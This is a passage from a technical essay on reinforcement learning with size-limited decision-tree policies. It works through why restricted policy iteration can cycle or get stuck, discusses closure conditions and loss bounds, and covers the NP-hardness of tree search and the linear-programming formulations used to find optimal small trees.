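| BAA | 4 | 20 | 20 |
| BBA | 4 | **24** | 24 |
| BBB | 4 | 14 | 14 |

From AAA, the step moves to BBA. The test x ≤ 2 puts states 1 and 2 in the same leaf, where action A has a total Q of 6 + 6 = 12 and B has 4 + 10 = 14. Choosing B loses 2 in state 1 and gains 4 in state 2. The policy improvement theorem doesn't apply here, because it requires that no state lose anything. BBA ends every episode in state 1, so it never reaches state 2, where it would gain, and the return falls from 6 to 4.

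Under BBA, an episode that reached state 2 would continue to state 3 and collect 10. Q(1, A) is therefore 10, and AAA now has the highest score. But AAA also takes A in state 2, so it earns 6 there, not the 10 used in its score. The algorithm returns to AAA, where it started, and will alternate between the two trees forever. Policy iteration's rule about ties doesn't help, because neither move involves a tie.

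### Weighting by visits makes it worse

BBA looked good because of a gain in a state it never reaches, so it seems sensible to count only the states that episodes pass through. Under AAA, an episode visits states 1 and 2 once each and state 3 not at all. With these visits as weights, recomputed in every round, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

| Current tree | Return | States visited | Its own score | Highest score |
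|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 6 | 1, 2 | 12 | 16, for ABB |
| ABB | 0 | 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 20, for BAA |
| BAA | 4 | 1 | 4 | 6, for AAA, AAB and ABB |

The first move is from AAA to ABB, the worst policy of all. States 2 and 3 share a leaf in ABB, but AAA never visits state 3, so the algorithm chooses the leaf's action for state 2 alone. It picks B, and the return falls to 0 because the new policy also takes B in state 3.

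From ABB, the algorithm moves to BAA, which takes the 4 in state 1 and stops, so state 1 is now the only state with any weight. All three trees that take A there score the same, although their returns are 6, 6 and 0. If the algorithm picks AAA or ABB, the cycle begins again. If it picks AAB, it stays there, because no tree scores higher than AAB under AAB's own values. AAB has the best return possible at depth 1, so the algorithm can succeed here, but only if it happens to break the tie that way.

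### What the score leaves out

The score can be compared with the exact change in return. The identity that Bastani and colleagues used to compare a student with its teacher holds for any two policies. If d′(s) is the number of times the *new* tree visits state s, then

return of T′ − return of T = Σ d′(s) [ Q(s, T′(s)) − V(s) ]

where Q and V still belong to the old tree. The term in brackets is the gain from a single departure in state s. For the move from AAA to ABB, the gains are 0, 4 and −10. The new tree visits every state once, so the true change is 0 + 4 − 10 = −6. The restricted step uses the old tree's visits, which leave out state 3, and expects a change of +4.

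The identity also explains why the wrong weights can't harm an ordinary greedy step. Every bracket is then zero or positive, so the sum is too, however often the new policy visits each state. When some leaves can gain in one state only by losing in another, the sign of the sum depends on how often the new tree visits each state. As with VIPER, those frequencies would have to be known before the tree is chosen, and they aren't.

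### Stuck although a small tree is optimal

In the cycle from AAA, a user could keep the best tree seen so far, which is AAA with a return of 6. No depth-1 tree has a higher return. But keeping the best tree doesn't help if the algorithm never reaches a good one.

A small change to the example produces this failure. Action A in state 1 now ends the episode with 9, action B moves to state 2, and an episode can start in any of the three states:

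| State | Chance of starting here | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 0.4 | end, reward 9 | move to state 2, reward 0 |
| x = 2 | 0.2 | end, reward 6 | move to state 3, reward 0 |
| x = 3 | 0.4 | end, reward 10 | end, reward 0 |

BBA now returns 10 from every state, which no policy can beat, and it needs only the test x ≤ 2. The size limit therefore does not lower the best achievable return. AAA returns 0.4 × 9 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.4 × 10 = 8.8.

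Suppose the algorithm starts from AAA and weights states by how often AAA visits them. Every episode under AAA ends after one action, so the visit frequencies are the starting probabilities. AAA scores 8.8, BBA scores 0.4 × 6 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.4 × 10 = 8.4, and the other four trees score less than 8.4. The algorithm therefore keeps AAA and stops.

The score undervalues BBA because it evaluates each departure from AAA separately. Taking B in state 1 is worth 10 if B follows in state 2, as it does under BBA, but Q(1, B) is only 6 because it is calculated with AAA choosing all later actions. In terms of the identity, BBA loses 3 in state 1 and gains 4 in state 2. BBA would visit state 2 in 60% of episodes, so the total change is 0.4 × (−3) + 0.6 × 4 = 1.2. The score instead uses AAA's visit rate for state 2, which is only 20%, so the change appears to be −0.4.

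Ordinary policy iteration solves this problem in two rounds. It first switches state 2 to B, which gives ABA with a return of 9.6. State 2 is then worth 10, so policy iteration switches state 1 as well. The starting and final policies are both small trees, but ABA needs two tests, which is too many, so the restricted algorithm can't make the first switch.

Equal weights would have worked here. BBA would score 26 and AAA 25, and the algorithm would move to BBA and stay there. But *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (Bhandari and Russo, 2019) gives an even smaller problem in which both weightings fail. There are two states, left and right, and the policy has to take the same action in both, like a tree with a single leaf. The penalty per step is 1 for staying on the left, 0 for staying on the right, and 2 for moving in either direction. With a discount factor above ½,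 the best policy is always to choose right.

DeWeese and Qu work through this problem with γ = 0.8 and a 60% chance of starting on the left. Always choosing left costs 5 from the left state and 6 from the right, for an average of 5.4. Always choosing right costs 2 and 0, for an average of 1.2. But if the current policy always chooses left, going right once from the left state costs 2 for the move plus 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 for returning and staying on the left. The total of 6.8 is worse than 5. Weighted by the current policy's discounted visits, 4.6 to the left state and 0.4 to the right, the total cost is 25.4 for "left" and 33.2 for "right". With equal weights, the totals are 11 and 11.6. In both cases the restricted step keeps a policy that costs 4.5 times as much as the best one.

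DeWeese and Qu call the one-step Q value *myopic* and propose testing a new policy for k steps before switching back to the old one. For example, going right four times from the left state costs 2 + 0.8⁴ × 6 ≈ 4.46, which is finally less than 5. They prove that a gradient method based on this idea gets exponentially close to the best deterministic policy in the class as k grows.

The theorem allows any set of deterministic policies, so in principle it covers small trees, but there are two difficulties in practice. First, the method works with probability distributions over the whole set, and with 100 possible tests and two actions there are more than 10¹⁶ ways to fill in a tree of depth 3. Second, the trial has to be long enough. In the original three-state example, a two-step trial of ABB from state 1 ends in state 3, where AAA then collects the 10. Only a three-step trial shows that ABB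 earns nothing. But three steps are the whole episode, so each tree's score is its return, and finding the highest score is the original problem.

### When the guarantee survives

The improvement theorem still applies if, for every tree within the size limit, some tree within the limit takes a highest-Q action in *every* state. With positive weights on all states, the restricted greedy step then returns an ordinary greedy policy, so the proof is unchanged. Bhandari and Russo call such a policy class closed under policy improvement. They stress that this condition is much weaker than requiring the class to contain all policies, but stronger than requiring it to contain an optimal one. In the modified example, the depth-1 trees include the optimal policy but are not closed, because they do not include the greedy policy for AAA.

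Xiong and colleagues, for example, state that their tree-restricted algorithm converges to an optimal policy if some tree within the limit is optimal and all weights are positive. But their proof also assumes that a tree within the limit can represent each greedy policy along the way. The modified example shows that the claim is false without this assumption.

Some problems do satisfy the condition. On Van Roy's queue, policy iteration that starts from a tree of depth 1 produces only trees of depth 1. Bhandari and Russo prove closure for an optimal stopping problem, in which threshold policies decide when to accept an offer or stop waiting.

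But a closed class must contain an unrestricted optimum, because policy iteration can start inside the class and never leave, and it always ends at such an optimum. So if the size limit lowers the best achievable return at all, closure fails for at least one small tree and the guarantee is lost.

A slightly larger tree may not help either. Sherman and colleagues point out that a richer class adds new policies and must also contain the greedy policy for each of them, so adding capacity can make the closure violation worse. In the three-state example, raising the depth to 2 restores closure, but only because a depth-2 tree can represent every possible policy.

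Closure is sufficient for success but not necessary. Bhandari and Russo show that in problems with a fixed number of periods and a separate rule for each, local search succeeds if the class contains an optimal policy and the one-period problems meet a further condition. Such a problem can be solved backwards, so the later rules are already optimal when an earlier one is chosen. This doesn't work for a single tree that applies at every step, because changing the tree for one step changes it for all the others.

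Sherman and colleagues replace closure with a weaker condition called *variational gradient dominance*. Roughly, it rules out policies that are far from the best in the class but that no small change seems to improve. They illustrate the difference with a problem in which the policy must again behave the same way in every state. From a central state, action u leads to a state where u costs 1 and b is free, and action b leads to a state where b costs 1 and u is free. Both of these states lead back to the centre. If the current policy always plays u, b looks better in both states it visits, so the restricted step switches to always playing b. For the same reason, the next step switches back to u, and the policy keeps alternating between the two.

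The best policy in this class plays each action half the time, which halves the cost. Sherman and colleagues prove that *policy mirror descent*, an algorithm that penalises large changes to the policy, finds this policy. Older results that rely on closure give an error bound too large to be meaningful here. *Convergence and Sample Complexity of First-Order Methods for Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the same criticism of bounds based on the *completeness error*, which measures how far a class is from being closed.

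However, these results don't apply to small trees. The theorem requires a convex class, meaning one that contains every random mixture of any two of its policies, and a mixture of two small trees is usually not a small tree. Even if mixtures are allowed, the modified example violates the condition, because AAA falls 1.2 short of the best tree and yet no small change towards another depth-1 tree improves it.

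### Bounds on the loss

If closure fails only slightly, the damage might be small. Farahmand and colleagues make this precise with the *worst-case greedy policy error*, written d(Π) for a class of policies Π. For each policy in the class, they compute its values, find the unrestricted greedy policy, and measure how far the best policy in the class falls short of it in weighted Q. The largest of these shortfalls is d(Π), which is zero if the class is closed.

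For the depth-1 trees in the original example, with a weight of ⅓ on each state, the worst case is BBA. Its unrestricted greedy policy, ABA, has a total Q of 30 over the three states, and the best small tree has 26. Multiplying the difference of 4 by the weight of ⅓ gives d(Π) = 4/3. In the modified example, with the starting probabilities as weights, the worst case is AAA (tied with BAA). The unrestricted greedy policy scores 9.6 there and the best tree scores 8.8, so d(Π) is 0.8 even though one of the trees is optimal.

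Their main theorem limits how far the final policy can fall short of the unrestricted optimum. With high probability, after K rounds, the loss is at most

2/(1 − γ) × [ C × (12 d(Π) + estimation errors) + γᴷ R_max ]

where R_max is the largest reward. The coefficient C measures how much more often some sequence of policies could visit a state than the weights allow for. If the weights ignore a state that matters, C can be infinite, which is what goes wrong when visit weights leave out state 3.

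The bound is too loose to be of much use when policies must be small trees. With γ = 0.9 and many rounds, C is at least 5 even in the most favourable case, so the bound is at least 1,200 times d(Π). Two policies can't differ in return by more than 20 R_max, so the bound is uninformative unless d(Π) is below R_max/60. Farahmand and colleagues note that the 12 could be brought close to 1 by making other constants larger, but a factor of about 100 would remain. The proof covers only problems with two actions. The bound also compares the result with the unrestricted optimum, so it doesn't show how close the algorithm comes to the best small tree.

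Their experiments are more encouraging than the bound. In one, an agent walks along a chain of 200 positions, with a reward of 1 at positions 10 to 15 and a reward of 0.1 at positions 180 to 190. The policy may change its action only once along the chain, so it is a depth-1 tree. The optimal policy doesn't meet this restriction, but the restricted algorithm, with equal weights, converged to the best depth-1 policy. It needed far fewer rounds than ordinary policy iteration needed to reach the optimal policy.

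By contrast, a policy chosen to match the optimal action in as many positions as possible did badly, even though it was computed from the exact optimal Q values. It matched the optimal policy over a long stretch where the choice hardly mattered and differed where the choice mattered most. With the smaller reward removed, the optimal policy had a single threshold, and the restricted algorithm found it within a few rounds.

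A size limit can even raise the return if the Q values are unreliable. Farahmand and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated HIV patient, where the policy decides which of two types of drug to give, and estimated the values from recorded data. Limiting the complexity of the policy improved the return by up to 24% over acting greedily on the estimated values, presumably because a simpler policy can't fit every error in the estimates. A limit that was too tight gave poor results. But each policy was a vote among 30 trees, so it was too large to read.

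The restricted step can therefore work well in practice. But the chain is an easy problem, because one threshold captures most of what a good policy needs. Neither the theorem nor the experiment gives a way to tell in advance whether a new problem is more like the chain or more like the three-state example.

### Small steps and mixtures of trees

The restricted step relies on visit frequencies that become outdated as soon as the policy changes. If the policy changes only a little, they remain nearly correct. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, built *conservative policy iteration* on this idea. It computes the restricted greedy policy with visit weights but doesn't switch to it completely. The new policy is a random mixture:

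new policy = (1 − α) × old policy + α × greedy policy

At each step, the new policy follows the greedy policy with probability α and the old policy otherwise. Scherrer explains that a suitable α makes each update an improvement, which removes the cycles.

In the original example, the algorithm starts from AAA, and the restricted greedy tree is ABB. A complete switch lowers the return from 6 to 0. With the mixture, the policy takes B in state 2 with probability α and, if it gets to state 3, takes A there with probability 1 − α. Its return is

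(1 − α) × 6 + α × (1 − α) × 10 = 6 + 4α − 10α²

The term 4α is the gain that the score predicted, 16 against 12. The term −10α² is the loss from choosing B in both states, which the score left out. This loss shrinks faster than the gain as α gets smaller, so any α below 0.4 is an improvement. The best choice is α = 0.2, with a return of 6.4. At that point no depth-1 tree has a higher score than the mixture, so the algorithm stops.

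A return of 6.4 is more than any single depth-1 tree achieves, but the resulting policy is no longer one fixed tree. It has to choose randomly between the two trees at every step, because choosing once and keeping that tree for the whole episode returns only 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 0 = 4.8. In this case, both trees can use the test x ≤ 1, so the mixture could still be written as one tree with a random action in one leaf. Trees with different tests generally don't combine into one tree this way, and a reader then needs all of them and their probabilities.

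Small steps also don't get the algorithm out of a local optimum. In the modified example, mixing AAA with a share α of BBA gives a return of 8.8 − 0.4α + 1.6α². A small α lowers the return, and the mixture beats AAA only when α exceeds 0.25. Conservative policy iteration considers only the linear term, −0.4α, so it stops at 8.8, although moving all the way to BBA would give 10. DeWeese and Qu explain that if the new action has a tiny probability at each step, taking it twice in one episode has a probability of that size squared, which vanishes from the gradient. But switching to BBA raises the return only if the policy takes B twice, first in state 1 and then in state 2.

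*Variance-Reduced Conservative Policy Iteration* (2022) shows that when the states are well covered and the completeness error is small, a policy that no small step can improve is close to the global optimum. For small trees, the completeness error is often too large.

Scherrer compares the guarantees of conservative policy iteration with those of the plain algorithm, which switches policies completely in each round. Both bounds on the loss grow with ε, the amount by which each step falls short of an unrestricted greedy step. For small trees, the size limit sets a minimum ε that more computation can't reduce. The conservative algorithm's guarantee can be arbitrarily better because its coefficient depends only on how often an *optimal* policy visits each state, while the plain algorithm's depends on every possible sequence of policies.

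The conservative algorithm needs many rounds. The number grows with 1/ε², compared with only log(1/ε) for the plain algorithm. For ε = 0.01, 1/ε² is 10,000 and log(1/ε) is about 5. The conservative algorithm also has to store every policy it has mixed in, so someone who wants a tree they can read could end up with thousands of trees, one of which is drawn at random before each decision.

Scherrer also analyses two methods that avoid randomness. The first uses its newest policy for the first action, the one before it for the second action, and so on back to the oldest. It has nearly the same guarantee as conservative policy iteration and needs about as few rounds as the plain algorithm, but it also keeps every policy. The second method keeps only the last m policies and cycles through them. With m = 3, a user would have three trees and would need to know which one to use next. A larger m strengthens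 the guarantee, while m = 1 leaves only one tree but makes the method identical to the plain algorithm.

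## What does the best small tree depend on, and how hard is it to find?

Ordinary policy iteration doesn't depend on where episodes start, because a single policy is best from every state. Small trees usually include no such policy, so the best tree for one starting distribution can be a poor choice for another. A search therefore has to compare whole trees by their returns, and no known method for this is fast in the worst case.

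### Why the Bellman optimality equation needs free choices

A set of policies is rectangular if it contains every combination of available actions across the different states, just as a rectangle contains every combination of a horizontal and a vertical position. In the three-state example, the set of all eight policies is rectangular, but the set of six depth-1 policies isn't, because ABA and BAB are missing.

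The Bellman optimality equation takes a separate maximum in each state. For state 1, it compares the return of 4 from action B with V(2), the best return from state 2. This assumes that a policy can take A in state 1 and still earn V(2) afterwards, which is always true in a rectangular set.

The equation is false for depth-1 trees. The best return any of them earns is 6 from state 1 and 10 from each of states 2 and 3. According to the equation, the value of state 1 should be the larger of 4 and 10. But only BBA earns 10 from state 2, and BBA takes B in state 1. An algorithm that solves the equation therefore computes a value for state 1 that no depth-1 tree can achieve.

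### The starting distribution

Grand-Clément and colleagues study what remains true without rectangularity in a problem with a fixed number of periods and a separate tree for each period. The tests in each tree are fixed, so only the actions at the leaves are left to choose. In an unrestricted MDP, some optimal policy is deterministic, ignores the past and is the same for every starting distribution. They prove that with fixed trees, the optimal policies may all depend on the starting distribution and the history of the episode, but at least one is always deterministic.

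In their example of how the best tree can depend on the starting state, there is one period and two states share a leaf. Action 1 costs 0 in the first state and 10 in the second, and action 2 does the opposite. The leaf should take action 1 if every episode starts in the first state, and action 2 if every episode starts in the second.

In the three-state example, the distribution of starting states also affects the choice of tests. Suppose an episode starts in state 2 with probability p and in state 1 otherwise.

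| Policy | Return from state 1 | Return from state 2 | Overall return |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA or AAB | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| BBA | 4 | 10 | 4 + 6p |
| BAA | 4 | 6 | 4 + 2p |
| BBB | 4 | 0 | 4 − 4p |
| ABB | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ABA (depth 2) | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If p is below 1/3, the best depth-1 policy is AAA, which needs no test (AAB ties with it). If p is above 1/3, the best is BBA, which needs the test x ≤ 2. No depth-1 tree is best from both states. The loss from the size limit also depends on p. It is 4 when p is at most 1/3, then falls steadily to zero at p = 1.

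Finding the best small tree therefore requires specifying where episodes start. A triage tree that is optimal for one hospital's patients may not be optimal for a hospital whose patients arrive in worse condition, even if the disease progresses the same way in both.

For processes that never end, Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan argue in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* that weighting states by the starting distribution gives too much importance to the start. They propose weighting each state by how often the policy visits it in the long run. Let v be the average value under these weights and r the average reward per step. In the long run, the next state has the same distribution as the current one, so averaging the Bellman equation gives v = r + γv, or v = r/(1 − γ). Maximising v is then the same as maximising the average reward per step,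 which doesn't depend on the start as long as every policy keeps returning to every state. This approach doesn't suit ventilator triage, because each patient's episode ends.

### History

Grand-Clément and colleagues use a two-period problem to show that history can matter. An episode starts in one of two states with equal probability, and there is nothing to decide in the first period. The first starting state leads to state L with probability 0.9, and the second leads to state R with probability 0.9. Otherwise, the episode moves to a third state, where both actions have zero cost. All three second-period states share a leaf. One action has a cost of 0 in L and 10 in R, and the other has a cost of 10 in L and 0 in R.

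Someone who remembers where the episode started always knows which action is safe and incurs no cost. Without that memory, each action is wrong in 45% of episodes, for an expected cost of 4.5. Choosing at random doesn't help, because every mixture of the two actions also has an expected cost of 4.5.

L and R fall in the same leaf, but the history distinguishes them. In an ordinary MDP, the state already contains everything relevant, so history adds nothing.

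Memory would also help in the three-state example. With the single test x ≤ 2, a policy could take A on its first visit to the left leaf and B on its second, and then take A in state 3. This returns 10, while the best depth-1 tree without memory returns 6. But the step count determines whether x is 1 or 2, so using it amounts to a second test that the tree doesn't show. A reader would have to track the count as well as read the tree.

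A designer can make such memory explicit by adding part of the history to the features. New York State's 2015 ventilator guidelines do this. At the reviews after 48 and 120 hours, a patient's priority depends on an organ failure score and on whether that score has improved since the last decision. Each extra feature adds tests for the search to consider, but the result is still an ordinary tree.

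### Randomness

The proof that a deterministic optimal policy exists starts with the first period in which an optimal policy randomises. With the rules for all other periods held fixed, the policy's expected cost is the average of the expected costs of the actions the leaf might take, weighted by their probabilities. An average is never lower than its smallest member, so the policy stays optimal if the leaf always takes the action with the lowest expected cost. Repeating this argument for the later periods removes all the randomness.

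The argument works only if the rule can change in one period without changing in the others. This isn't possible when a single tree applies at every step, and in that case randomness can help. The random mixture of AAA and ABB in the previous section beat every deterministic depth-1 tree because an episode can pass through the same leaf twice, so the return is not a simple average over actions.

Singh and colleagues show that the difference can be as large as one likes. Their example has two states that look the same to the policy. In each state, one action earns R and moves to the other state, while the other action loses R and stays put. The correct action is different in the two states. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the policies have these returns:

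| Policy | Return |
|---|---|
| Correct action in every state (needs to see the state) | 10 |
| Alternate between the two actions, worst case | 8 |
| Choose at random with equal probability | 0 |
| Always the same action, best case | −8 |

All the gaps grow in proportion to R, so merging just two states can cause an arbitrarily large loss. Allowing randomness recovers only part of that loss.

Requiring a deterministic tree is thus a real restriction, usually accepted for practical reasons. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025) recommends deterministic policies where predictability and safety are essential, and Kohler and colleagues regard interpreting random policies as an open problem.

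### With one decision, the tests are the hard part

Choosing the tests and choosing the actions both make the search hard, and a problem with a single decision isolates the difficulty of choosing tests. Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that such a problem is the same as fitting an optimal classification tree. States become data points and actions become labels. The penalty for giving a data point a label is the cost of that action in that state, multiplied by the probability of starting there. The translation also works in reverse, so a method that solves either problem solves the other.

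Finding an optimal classification tree is NP-hard, a result that Grand-Clément and colleagues credit to a 1976 paper by Hyafil and Rivest. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give fast methods for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. "Fast" means that the running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the input. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

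The one-decision problem is easy once the tests are fixed, because the best action at each leaf is the one with the lowest total cost over that leaf's states, regardless of the actions at the other leaves.

### With several decisions, the actions are hard as well

When an episode can pass through several leaves, the best action in one leaf depends on the actions in the others. Ciocan and Mišić (2018) study this in *Interpretable Optimal Stopping* for problems where the only decision is when to stop. For example, a transplant patient can accept the organ on offer or wait for the next one. The same tree applies in every period, and each leaf is labeled "stop" or "go". An episode ends when it reaches a "stop" leaf, so the actions in any leaves it would have reached later have no effect on it.

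Ciocan and Mišić prove that choosing the leaf actions is NP-hard even when all the tests are fixed. They show that a fast method for choosing these actions would also solve minimum vertex cover, the standard NP-hard problem of selecting as few points in a network as possible so that every line has at least one selected endpoint.

For example, in a network with three points, a, b and c, and two lines, a–b and b–c, the smallest cover is b alone. The corresponding tree has one leaf for each point, plus a waiting leaf and a bonus leaf. There are five equally likely episodes, one for each line and one for each point. The table shows which leaf each episode visits in each period, with the reward for stopping there in brackets.

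| Episode | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line a–b | waiting (0) | a (1) | b (1) |
| Line b–c | waiting (0) | b (1) | c (1) |
| Point a | a (0) | waiting (0) | bonus (¼) |
| Point b | b (0) | waiting (0) | bonus (¼) |
| Point c | c (0) | waiting (0) | bonus (¼) |

The waiting leaf should be set to "go" and the bonus leaf to "stop". Setting a point's leaf to "stop" earns 1 from every line that ends there but loses that point's bonus. With "stop" only at b, the five episodes earn a total of 1 + 1 + ¼ + ¼ = 2.5. They earn 2.25 with "stop" at a and c, and 0.75 with "stop" at none of the three points.

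In a larger network, Ciocan and Mišić make the bonuses so small that together they are worth less than a single line. The best actions therefore cover every line and select as few points as possible, so finding them solves the vertex cover problem.

This construction uses three periods, but two are enough. Suppose the reward for stopping is 0 in the first period and 1 in the second. An episode that goes from one leaf to another earns the reward of 1 only if the action is "go" at the first leaf and "stop" at the second. Choosing the best actions means dividing the leaves into a "go" group and a "stop" group so that as many episodes as possible cross from the first group to the second. This is the maximum directed cut problem, which is also NP-hard.

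The problem is also hard when other parts of the tree are fixed. Ciocan and Mišić prove that choosing which feature each test uses is NP-hard when the thresholds and actions are fixed, and so is choosing the thresholds when the features and actions are fixed. Choosing the actions remains NP-hard even when the state has only one feature.

### A leaf hides the state

The same difficulty was known from partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), which are MDPs in which the policy receives only an observation, such as a sensor reading, instead of the state. Several states may give the same observation. A memoryless policy chooses its action from the current observation alone.

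A tree with fixed tests creates this situation, with the leaf as the observation. The policy can depend only on which leaf the state falls in, so choosing the leaf actions means finding a deterministic memoryless policy. The examples of Singh and colleagues carry over because their observations also divide the states into separate groups. If the states are numbered so that each group's numbers are consecutive, a tree with one leaf per group can reproduce any such division by testing the state's number.

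Singh and colleagues explain why these problems have no single best policy for all states. Changing the policy changes both the value of each state and how likely each state is given an observation. Changing the action in one leaf of a tree can therefore change which action is best in another.

Kohler and colleagues cite Littman's 1994 proof that finding the best deterministic memoryless policy is NP-hard, even if all the transition probabilities and rewards are known. *My Brain is Full* (2013) credits the result to earlier work by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, and adds that such policies are hard even to approximate. The problem is harder still with unlimited memory. For a fixed number of periods it is PSPACE-hard, so it is believed to be harder than problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. A memoryless policy is easy to check, because solving one set of Bellman equations gives its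 return.

Allowing random actions can make the search harder. The best deterministic tree with a single leaf is easy to find by trying each action. A single leaf can also choose its action at random, with fixed probabilities that don't depend on the state. Vlassis and colleagues prove in *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs* (2011) that finding the best such policy is NP-hard.

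In an ordinary POMDP the observations are given, but with a tree they have to be chosen along with the actions. Andriushchenko and colleagues describe the task as colouring the states in a way that a small tree can produce, then giving each colour an action.

Kohler and colleagues bring both choices into a single POMDP by treating each test as an action. At first, the policy's only input is the range of each feature. It can test whether a feature is at or below a threshold, which narrows that feature's range, or take an ordinary action, which changes the state and resets the ranges. In the three-state example, the policy starts with the range 1 to 3. If it tests whether x ≤ 2 and the result is yes, the range becomes 1 to 2, and the policy can then take A or B or run another test.

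A deterministic policy that depends only on these ranges is a decision tree, provided that it eventually takes an ordinary action. If the policy were random, the same range could lead to different subtrees. It also can't use the state itself, because then it could choose actions without any questions. A reward or penalty for each question controls the size of the tree. Kohler and colleagues use this equivalence to explain why learning algorithms often fail to find even a depth-1 tree.

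The number of memoryless policies is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of observations. Even the three-state example has six possible ranges and four actions (A, B and two questions), which gives 4⁶ = 4,096 memoryless policies. These represent only eight different policies for the original MDP.

### What hardness means for a small tree

NP-hardness describes how the running time grows with the size of the input in the worst case. In the vertex cover proof, the tree needs a leaf for every point in the network, so it grows with the network. A tree for a human reader has a fixed limit, such as eight leaves, so the proof does not apply to it. Ciocan and Mišić point out that with a fixed number of leaves, one can try every combination of actions in polynomial time. One can also try every combination of tests in polynomial time, because only thresholds that separate different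 feature values matter, and each feature has at most as many of those as there are states.

But polynomial time can still be far too long, because the number of tests in the tree appears as an exponent. The following table assumes 100 candidate tests, two actions, and a millisecond to evaluate each tree.

| Depth | Choices of tests | Choices of actions | Time to try all trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4 | 0.4 seconds |
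| 2 | 1 million | 16 | 4.4 hours |
| 3 | 100 trillion | 256 | about 800,000 years |

For small trees, almost all of the computation goes into choosing the tests. Once the tests of a depth-3 tree are fixed, trying all 256 combinations of actions takes about a quarter of a second, although choosing actions is NP-hard in general.

A search that can rule out many trees at once may also finish much sooner than one that tries every tree. Vos and Verwer's OMDT needed only five minutes to match the unrestricted optimum on blackjack. Andriushchenko and colleagues' method can handle hundreds of thousands of states if a small tree with the desired return exists. Memoryless policies can also do well despite the worst-case results. *Learning Policies with External Memory* reports that they perform fairly well in many partially observable problems, and that some learning methods often find good ones.

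## How can the best small tree be written as one optimisation problem?

The best small tree can be found by solving a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. In OMDT, Vos and Verwer's MILP, some variables describe the tree and others describe how often its policy visits each state. A general-purpose solver chooses all of them together, so it evaluates each tree using the state visits that the tree's own policy produces, whereas the restricted greedy step used weights that did not depend on the new tree. If the solver runs to the end, it also proves that no other tree of the same size has a higher return.

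### The linear program in state values

The unrestricted problem doesn't need whole-number variables. Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues (2019), in *Large-Scale Markov Decision Problems via the Linear Programming Dual*, credit Manne with first writing the Bellman optimality equation as a linear program, in 1960, the year in which Howard published policy iteration. With p₀(s) for the probability that an episode starts in state s, the program is:

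minimise Σ p₀(s) V(s)

subject to V(s) ≥ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) for every state s and action a

One inequality per action replaces the maximum over actions in the Bellman equation. The optimal values satisfy all these inequalities, and any other values that do are at least as high, so minimising the values gives the optimal ones.

In the three-state example every episode starts in state 1, so the program minimises V(1) subject to six inequalities:

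- V(1) ≥ V(2) and V(1) ≥ 4
- V(2) ≥ 6 and V(2) ≥ V(3)
- V(3) ≥ 10 and V(3) ≥ 0

V(3) must be at least 10, so V(2) and V(1) must be too. The minimum is 10, the return of ABA.

A limit on tree size is hard to add because the program has no variable for the policy, which is only implied by which inequalities hold with equality. The best depth-1 tree, AAA, has values 6, 6 and 10, which violate V(2) ≥ V(3), so the program excludes it. Dropping the inequalities for actions that a tree doesn't take would allow AAA. But because the program minimises, its solution would then be the tree with the lowest return, which is ABB with 0. Vos and Verwer therefore switched to a program that describes the policy directly.

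### The linear program in visits

Every linear program has a *dual*, a second linear program with one variable for each constraint of the first and one constraint for each variable. If an optimum exists, both have the same optimal value. Here the dual has a variable x(s, a) for every state and action:

maximise Σ R(s, a) x(s, a)

subject to Σ x(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′) for every state s, and x(s, a) ≥ 0

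The variable x(s, a) is a visit frequency, the expected discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s. The left side of the constraint sums over the actions in s, and the right side sums over every state s′ and action a′ that can lead to s. The return is the sum of each state-action pair's reward multiplied by its visit frequency.

The constraint requires a policy to leave each state as often as it starts there or arrives from another state, with arrivals discounted for the extra step. Dolgov and Durfee call this conservation of flow in *Resource Allocation Among Agents with MDP-Induced Preferences* (2011). In their example, a delivery truck can be reliable, worn or broken, with an equal chance of starting in each condition, and γ = 0.9. Under the optimal policy, the discounted counts are 4.9 for delivering with a reliable truck, 4.8 for servicing a worn one and 0.3 for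 repairing a broken one. They add up to 1/(1 − γ) = 10.

The three-state example has these flow constraints:

- x(1, A) + x(1, B) = 1
- x(2, A) + x(2, B) = x(1, A)
- x(3, A) + x(3, B) = x(2, B)

The table shows the visits of ABA and AAA.

| Variable | Reward per visit | ABA | AAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| x(1, A) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x(1, B) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| x(2, A) | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| x(2, B) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x(3, A) | 10 | 1 | 0 |
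| x(3, B) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Return | | 10 | 6 |

Both columns satisfy the constraints, and without further restrictions the solver picks ABA. AAB has the same visits as AAA, because neither policy reaches state 3.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues cite a theorem from Puterman's textbook that every policy's visits satisfy the flow constraints and that every solution of the constraints belongs to some policy. The probability of action a in state s is x(s, a) divided by the total visits to s. (In a state with no visits, any action will do.)

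The dual suits the search for a small tree because it contains the policy's behaviour explicitly, so one can forbid an action by setting its x to zero. It also treats the visits as unknowns and ties them to the policy through the flow constraints, whereas VIPER and the restricted greedy step would have needed the new tree's visits before choosing the tree. For ABB, these constraints set x(1, A), x(2, B) and x(3, B) to one visit each, all of which earn nothing, and the misleading prospect of 10 from state 3 does not enter the calculation.

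### Why a shared leaf needs whole numbers

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that optimising a policy is a nonconvex problem in the policy's parameters but a linear one in how often the policy takes each action in each state. For a small tree, the problem becomes nonconvex again as soon as two states have to share a leaf.

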